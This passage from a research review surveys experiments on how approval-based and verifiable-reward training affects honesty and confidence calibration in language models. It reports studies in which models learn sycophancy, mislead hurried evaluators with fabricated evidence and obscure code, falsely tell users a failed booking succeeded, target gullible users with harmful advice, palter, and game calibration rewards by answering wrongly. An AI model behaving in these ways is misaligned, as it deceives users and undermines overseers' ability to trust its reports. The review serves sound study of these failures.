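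Even if a model reached the optimum exactly, it could have done so in more than one way. In the leap-year example, the biased judge's optimum is for the model to say "yes" 76% of the time. One model could do this because training had changed what it represents about the calendar. Another could still represent correctly that 1900 was not a leap year, but say "yes" because the user wants to hear it. Both would earn the same reward, but only the second would be dishonest.

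## Experiments that train models on human approval

In theory, the damage that training on human approval can do depends on which answers judges overrate. Researchers can measure this in existing comparison data before training a model.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection released by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In each pair a crowdworker had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 then compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own beliefs and preferences. Each comparison became a number $\phi_i$ (+1, 0 or −1), and a regression learned a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature to predict the crowdworker's choice:

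$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

The regression uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of features a person can read. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it hadn't seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Even the strongest features shifted an answer's chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among them, even when the researchers dropped a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. Matching the user's beliefs conflicts with truthfulness only when the user is wrong, and even a small preference for agreement can matter in those cases because training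 can exaggerate it.

However, GPT-4 counted every kind of match with the user, so an answer that respected a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe got the same label as one that endorsed a false belief. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, in 41,783 items from three collections. In Anthropic's collection, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from annotators in five countries. In all three collections, the two answers most often tied on how far they agreed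 with the user.

Much of that gap came from valid claims, where agreeing is the right thing to do. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So people don't seem to have a general taste for flattery that all preference data passes on. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, if most users' claims in a collection are valid, a reward model may learn from even harmless data to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is valid.

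Sharma and colleagues tested how often a reward model scores a convincing falsehood above the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for comment. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a separate reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but in the hardest of eight difficulty groups the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Since adding an explanation made a large difference, the terseness of the bare corrections probably accounts for much of the 95%.

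Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies without access to the internet. They also tended to choose the reply that corrected the misconception with an explanation over the one that agreed with it, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so wounded pride can't explain their mistakes.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise a text the user said they liked, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude, fewer of the chosen answers repeated the user's mistake about a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval in that stage can't be its only source.

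### Pushing too hard on a learned judge

The earlier *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens when training pushes a reward model's score ever higher. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a language model was then trained to score well on the smaller models. Its score on the smaller models kept rising, but its gold score rose at first and then fell.

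They measured how far the model had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and by $d = 7.4$ the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. The drift penalty did not raise the best gold score available at a given distance. It only acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

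Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that also relates performance to the amount of preference data and closely fits their experimental results.

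All of this work measures success by another model's scores. A falling gold score shows that the trained model's answers have drifted away from those the gold judge rates highly, which may or may not be the true ones. An experiment on how training for human approval affects truthfulness needs tasks with known answers and human judges.

### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, designed an experiment around three rewards: whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the score used in training. The training score stands in for the person's judgment because asking people about every answer would cost too much. If training raises both the score and people's judgments while correctness stays flat, the model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

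The experiments used two tasks. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose between two possible answers to a question and argued for its choice. The reference answers came from several readers who had no time limit. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

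For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the general one on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This score correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). However, it is a weak checker designed to imitate hurried people, and no judge evaluated the programs during training.

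The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, while the evaluators' verdicts changed a great deal:

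| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The figure there rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

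The evaluators' comments suggest how the model misled them. On QuALITY, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its fake quotations were relevant. On APPS, the trained model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions. In one case, its program passed 32.6% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.1%. One evaluator found the flaw in the better program by reading it. The worse program was hard to follow, so a different evaluator relied on writing three tests, and the program passed all of them.

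In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report repeating the training with correctness as the reward, so that a QuALITY answer had to match the reference and a program had to pass every test. Correctness rose, and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than in the original training. On QuALITY, the arguments stayed unconvincing because they did not affect the reward, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. On APPS, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, though the comparison there is between a thorough checker and a weak one.

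These results don't establish that the model internally represented its answers as wrong. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model from this experiment. This model may not have represented its mistakes internally, or the probe may have learned something specific to the deliberately trained model.

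### The judge that never saw the story

The experiment became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later tried to build on it. When they reran the original code on QuALITY with the general reward model, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The supplied starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

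Two features of the code could explain this. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received only roughly the first 480 tokens of the story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that they lacked the information needed to answer about 86–88% of the questions, which suggests that the model mostly couldn't find the right answer.

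They fixed the setup with the general reward model by giving both the language model and the reward model the full text of the story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

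Since several things had changed at once, they also tested the new model and prompts while withholding the story from the reward model and shortening it for the language model, as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain must have come from the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the small decline in the original experiment depended on some other detail, which they did not identify.

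Wen and colleagues replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They argued that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than a frontier laboratory may well do the same. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that earlier research on supervising models had also used judges who couldn't read the text. They accepted that "intentionality is a spectrum" but stood by their claim that their model shows unintended deception.

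The point about cut inputs is fair, but it means the result is about training with missing information. The defence of the blind reward model is weaker, because Wen's human evaluators had the passage and the reward model standing in for them did not. In the earlier research, judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The original paper also never discusses the omission. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs too, so a reader couldn't have learned much from it.

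Much of the original remains untested because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the run with the task-specific reward model or the training on programs. They did find that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might push a model towards dense code. In the forum version, however, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS result. The missing human study matters most, because a model could become both more accurate and more misleading. The repaired model still got 28% of its questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training.

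Even so, the repaired run shows that training on approval can teach accuracy when the judge has access to the facts. The reward model had the story available when it scored each answer, and training raised accuracy by 23 points. The tasks on which InstructGPT made up less content also supplied all the necessary information in the prompt. The judge's access to the facts may matter more than whether the judge is a person or a program.

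### Training on users' reactions

Users who give a thumbs-up usually have little information for judging the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on this kind of feedback from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad reactions.

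In one setting, users asked an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model was a version of Llama 3 with safety training. At first it reported the error, and users tended to rate it lower for doing so. After a few rounds of training, it told users the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as though it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. This closely resembles the theoretical case in which hiding a failed installation scores better than reporting it. In another setting, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

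In conversations that resembled therapy, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of things like drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions no longer called those users gullible. A model trained like this would look fine in nearly every conversation a tester might sample. The standard sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often showed no change, even in models trained entirely on exploitable users.

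Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful advice, though it improved scores on safety tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter could catch a plain lie, but users still disliked hearing about errors, and talking them out of booking was another way to avoid mentioning one.

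All of these users were simulated, and the researchers' prompts determined what they liked, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward a false confirmation or bad advice. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify the users who do, even if the training method isn't especially powerful. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same behaviour.

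Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning privately before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, although training had never rewarded any written reasoning. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The result doesn't show whether the model had come to "believe" its excuses or was just producing more of the kind of text that had earned approval.

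### What the model says and what it appears to believe

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the difference. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. In their main test, an assistant helps a shopper who wants a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices of three products. The researchers varied the assistant's notes on the cheapest product, which stated that it had the feature, stated that it didn't, or left the feature out.

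One study compared Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. Before training, Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had a feature in 11.8% of the cases where the model's notes listed that feature as absent. After training, it did so in 67.9%. When the notes didn't mention the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Users gave the top rating to more than 80% of replies after training.

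To see whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its first token as its belief, $p$. They then compared $p$ with what it told the shopper, $y$, which is 1 for a claim that the feature is there and 0 for a claim that it isn't. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

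where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model whose claims follow its beliefs scores near 0, and one whose claims ignore them scores near 1. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. The extra assurances were concentrated where the model's measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't lost track of the truth so much as stopped being committed to reporting it.

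That is the best evidence in these experiments that approval can damage honesty and leave knowledge mostly intact, but the measurement is indirect because a multiple-choice answer is also an output. A shopper's question resembles the training conversations more than a quiz does, so training may have changed how the model answers shoppers without changing how it answers quizzes. In that case, neither answer need reflect what the model "really" believes. The index can also rise for a purely arithmetical reason, since a model that says yes almost every time has little variation in its claims, and low variation tends to lower a correlation. The comparison of claims with the assistant's notes doesn't have this second problem, and it is still strong evidence of dishonesty.

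RLHF also changed which kind of misleading language did the most harm. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind worsened a shopper's purchase. After training, the most harmful was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Checking each sentence for truth would not catch this. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale.

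### Why users and paid annotators may teach different things

Williams and colleagues give a reason to distinguish between approval from users and approval from paid annotators, though people often treat the results as interchangeable. A model talking to a user learns about the person who will grade it from the user's opinions, mood and history. A model whose answers go to an annotator normally knows nothing about that annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But if annotators hold the conversations themselves, they reveal as much as a user would.

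Users also grade answers about their own beliefs and plans, which Shapira and colleagues conjectured would make sycophancy worse. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, which fits the conjecture. The evidence is only suggestive, because the collections contain different prompts and answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were asked to choose as if the requests were their own, had a smaller gap on those claims but the largest gap overall.

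Users and annotators also differ in when they judge an answer and what information they have. A user clicks before finding out that the ticket doesn't exist or the phone has no 5G. A company can give an annotator the tool's error message, the product table or the full story, and can pay for the time to read it. Companies may not do this, though, and an annotator with three minutes and no sources may be little better able to judge the answer than a user.

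The instructions given to a judge may matter as much as access. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Llama model, with a language model as the judge. Some rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and matching rubrics played the same values down. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. The researchers had chosen values that were likely to have this effect, and rubrics based on randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. The effect was small even under these favourable conditions, but it came from changing only what the judge was told to value.

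Williams and colleagues expected annotators to be harder to game than users, so they took Wen's human study as a cautious estimate of what would happen with real users. The re-examination, which shares an author with their paper, weakens that inference because the models in Wen's study were trained under a judge with less information than most annotators would have. The evidence against user feedback is stronger because it comes from both simulations and a real product, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which a later section covers.

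## Experiments on how confident models say they are

A model can mislead users by sounding more confident than its accuracy justifies, even when each answer is its best guess. Several groups have measured how training on human approval or verifiable rewards affects a model's confidence, and some have rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately.

### Measuring confidence

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier score for a set of answers is the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better on both. Suppose four models each get six out of ten questions right:

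| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (3 right), 60% on five (3 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five answers (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model that always says 60% has no calibration error, but a user can't tell which of its answers to trust. The model that says 80% or 40% gives the user some indication, and it has a better Brier score as a result. For the model that always says 100%, calibration error and Brier score both equal its share of wrong answers. If it learned to get eight of ten questions right and still always said 100%, both would fall to 0.20. So a drop in calibration error during training doesn't show that a model has learned anything about its own limits.

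Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter "B", or they can ask it to state its confidence as a number. A model may give "B" a probability of 0.99 but write that it is 60% sure. Most users see only what the model writes.

### Training on approval

Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. They compare the model's token probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterwards, although it improved the model's scores on measures of factuality. The plots cover post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much of the change came from training on human approval.

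*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. The paper explains that pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers both use a proper scoring rule as their loss, which penalises wrong probabilities, while DPO does not. At least some of the damage to calibration seems reversible, since *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on domain knowledge greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers.

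*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the reward model causes language models to overstate their confidence when they put it into words. The study used about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer, and added a line to the answers giving a confidence from 0 to 10. In one test, the reward model scored the same answer twice, once with a random confidence between 7 and 10 and once with one between 0 and 3. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave the high-confidence copy the higher score for 97% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, ArmoRM scored the worse one higher 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither had a confidence line. A DPO model used as a reward model had a weaker bias in the same direction, scoring the high-confidence copy higher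 about 60% of the time.

Raters may not have taught the reward models this preference directly. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the models probably generalised from text that sounded confident.

Leng and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse. Calibration error rose after PPO in only 11 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt style and test set they compared. Accuracy usually improved, which tends to lower the error. The training prompts also didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had few scores to affect. When the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, the error rose above its starting level in 15 of the 24 combinations.

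They tried two corrections. One fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low on answers that raters chose, and low above high on answers that raters rejected. The other removes the confidence line, has the reward model score the bare answer, and then adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the bare answer, $\Delta$ is a running average of earlier scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if the model claims certainty and loses one if it claims no confidence. The reverse is true for an answer 1 point below average.

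Compared with ordinary PPO, fine-tuning the reward model lowered calibration error in 23 of the 24 combinations, and adjusting the score lowered it in all 24. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, Llama 3's calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.191 with the fine-tuned reward model and to 0.155 with the adjusted score, and accuracy rose slightly. But without written reasoning, the model solved only about one problem in ten, and its calibration error stayed above 0.80.

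Both corrections use a judge's preference as a substitute for the truth. The adjustment is also linear in $s$, so the stated confidence that earns the most reward is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model's expected score is below or above average. This can reduce blanket overconfidence, but it never makes an intermediate confidence, such as 70%, the best-rewarded choice.

### Checkers that score only the answer

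Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce known answers. They used 500 training examples per task and took the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on common-sense questions:

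| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| RLVR | 83.8% | 0.148 |

RLVR produced the most accurate model but hardly changed calibration. The starting model was already very overconfident. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models, the models gave the final token a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of the answers, whether or not the answer was right. There were therefore hardly any low-confidence answers for training to make more common.

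This appears to happen because the final token just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning behind an answer with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer, the model switched to the new answer in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. So for a model that reasons first, this measure mostly shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

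That weakens the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models learned to answer without any reasoning, so all of their uncertainty had to show up in the answer token. The gap between 0.060 and 0.148 could come from the training method, the reasoning, or both. Supervised fine-tuning also uses a loss that penalises misplaced probability, so in effect it scores confidence too.

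Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and used the probability of the whole response as its confidence. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. To remove the effect of rising accuracy, they also measured the error only in bins where confidence was higher than accuracy, and there it rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

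But when the researchers asked the same models to state their confidence, this overconfidence measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Training seems to have made the model more overconfident under one way of reading its confidence and less under the other. The measure is also a little suspect, because the reported values exceed ordinary calibration error, which should be impossible under the paper's formula. Perhaps the researchers averaged over only the overconfident bins, in which case part of the change could come from different answers falling into those bins.

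*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer improvement in the calibration of stated confidence. It compared released models at successive stages of training: ordinary chat models, models from the same family fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and models that other developers had then trained further with reinforcement learning on code or mathematics. The table gives the calibration error of their stated confidence.

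| | AIME, 14B | AIME, 32B | SimpleQA, 14B | SimpleQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.625 | 0.623 |
| Imitation of R1's reasoning | 0.342 | 0.240 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 0.222 | 0.183 | 0.705 | 0.624 |

Only the step from imitation to further reinforcement learning is relevant to the effect of checkers, and calibration improved at that step in every column. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, because the larger model's accuracy on AIME fell from 65.7% to 51.3% at that step, yet its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than before.

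On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the reasoning models were no better calibrated than the chat models, and mostly worse. But Zeng and colleagues counted only the questions a model attempted. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the 14B chat model declined 1,136 questions, while the two reasoning models built from the same family declined about 100 each. The chat model therefore skipped many of the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

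### Rewards that score the confidence too

One way to keep a model's confidence in check is to score it along with the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR, the method from the first section, whose reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 0.3 gives a reward of $1-0.49=0.51$ when it is right and $-0.09$ when it is wrong, or 0.09 on average. Stating 1.0 gives 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, or −0.4 on average.

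For a chance $p$ of being right and a stated confidence $q$, the average reward simplifies to

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Damani and colleagues' theorem follows directly. For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when $q$ equals $p$. That reward is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. In theory, rewarding accurate confidence therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had only been pretrained. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these so that the model would have good reason to be unsure of some answers. They then tested the trained models on six other datasets.

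| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's Brier score on HotpotQA was also 0.37, and the model got 37% of the questions wrong. These figures match the pattern in the last row of the ten-question table, so the model was probably claiming near-certainty almost every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's because it answered more questions correctly. On the other tests, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

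Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, at almost the same accuracy. On tests outside mathematics, RLCR's error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR, though RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward, rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models write before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues told the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model told to skip the analysis still had an error of only 0.09. The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects, where the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

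#### Getting paid to be wrong

A small change to the reward formula can let a model exploit it by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies such rewards. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success receives −0.21 on average.

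Adding 1 for a right answer removes the incentive to give up in RLCR, but not if the designer doubles the Brier term. An honest attempt then earns $p-2p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one-half, so the model earns more by giving up on any question it expects to get wrong more often than right. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its reward rises with confidence for right answers, falls with confidence for wrong ones, and, at the lowest confidence, is at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one.

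They also connect these rewards to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which the model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold $t$. Averaging those penalties over all thresholds, and treating the model as having answered whenever its stated confidence is above $t$, gives a safe reward. Weighting each threshold by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly RLCR's formula.

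Training a small Qwen2.5 model on the Brier score alone drove its accuracy close to zero on all four datasets. On the modified HotpotQA dataset, training on correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on the easy questions, 43% on the medium ones and 21% on the hard ones. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy was 53%, 23% and 10%, and the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. RLCR's formula gave 63%, 42% and 20%, almost the same as correctness alone.

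The theory was a good but incomplete guide to these results. The doubled Brier term did almost no harm on one mathematics dataset and destroyed accuracy on another. On the second, a reward that the theory counts as safe, because it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, reduced accuracy on the easiest questions from 53% to 33%. Training with a safe reward can still go badly for other reasons.

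#### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training, whatever is true at the optimum. They compare the direction in which a small change to the model would improve accuracy with the direction that would improve calibration. The product of the two is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for miscalibration, $c$ is average confidence, $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\phi$ is the confidence attached to each answer. In an overconfident model, raising $c$ raises the penalty. If right answers also tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, the covariance is positive and the whole expression is negative. In other words, making right answers more common raises average confidence, when an overconfident model needs to lower it.

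But the proof holds the accuracy target fixed, and the training improves accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with confidence 0.9 in its right answers and 0.8 in its wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 above accuracy. If training makes it right 50% of the time, average confidence rises to 0.85, but the gap shrinks to 0.35. The conflict is real for a fixed target, but calling it fundamental, as Ma and colleagues do, seems too strong.

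In their experiments, RLCR was less accurate than plain RLVR on AIME 2024, at 32.8% against 40.0%. The gap was much smaller over all five mathematics tests, at 56.5% against 57.4%. Plain RLVR scored 60.4% when the model wasn't asked for its confidence, so the request itself may account for much of the apparent loss of accuracy.

DCPO rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward changes only its own part of the text. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers in its group, which makes the signal less noisy. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and code. Its method reads confidence from the model in a form that ordinary gradient descent can train.

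The starting model can limit all of these methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that if a model states nearly the same confidence every time, reinforcement learning has too little variety to learn from. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a wider range of confidence levels improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning targets were based on how often the model's own sampled answers were right.

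### Future events as the checker

Forecasting suits this kind of reward well because the outcome eventually becomes known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability that the event would happen. Its reward was the negative Brier score. The Brier score alone is safe here because the model can't improve its score by changing the outcome.

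Each event either happens or doesn't, and nobody knows what the right probability was. But over thousands of questions, forecasting 70% for a group of events earns the most reward if about 70% of them happen. The researchers showed the model each question once, in chronological order, so that it couldn't memorise outcomes.

On 1,265 later questions, the starting model had a Brier score of 0.215 and a calibration error of 0.089. After training, seven forecasts combined scored 0.190 and 0.062. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time of the study, scored 0.202 and 0.093. Market prices scored better than any of the models, at 0.151 and 0.043.

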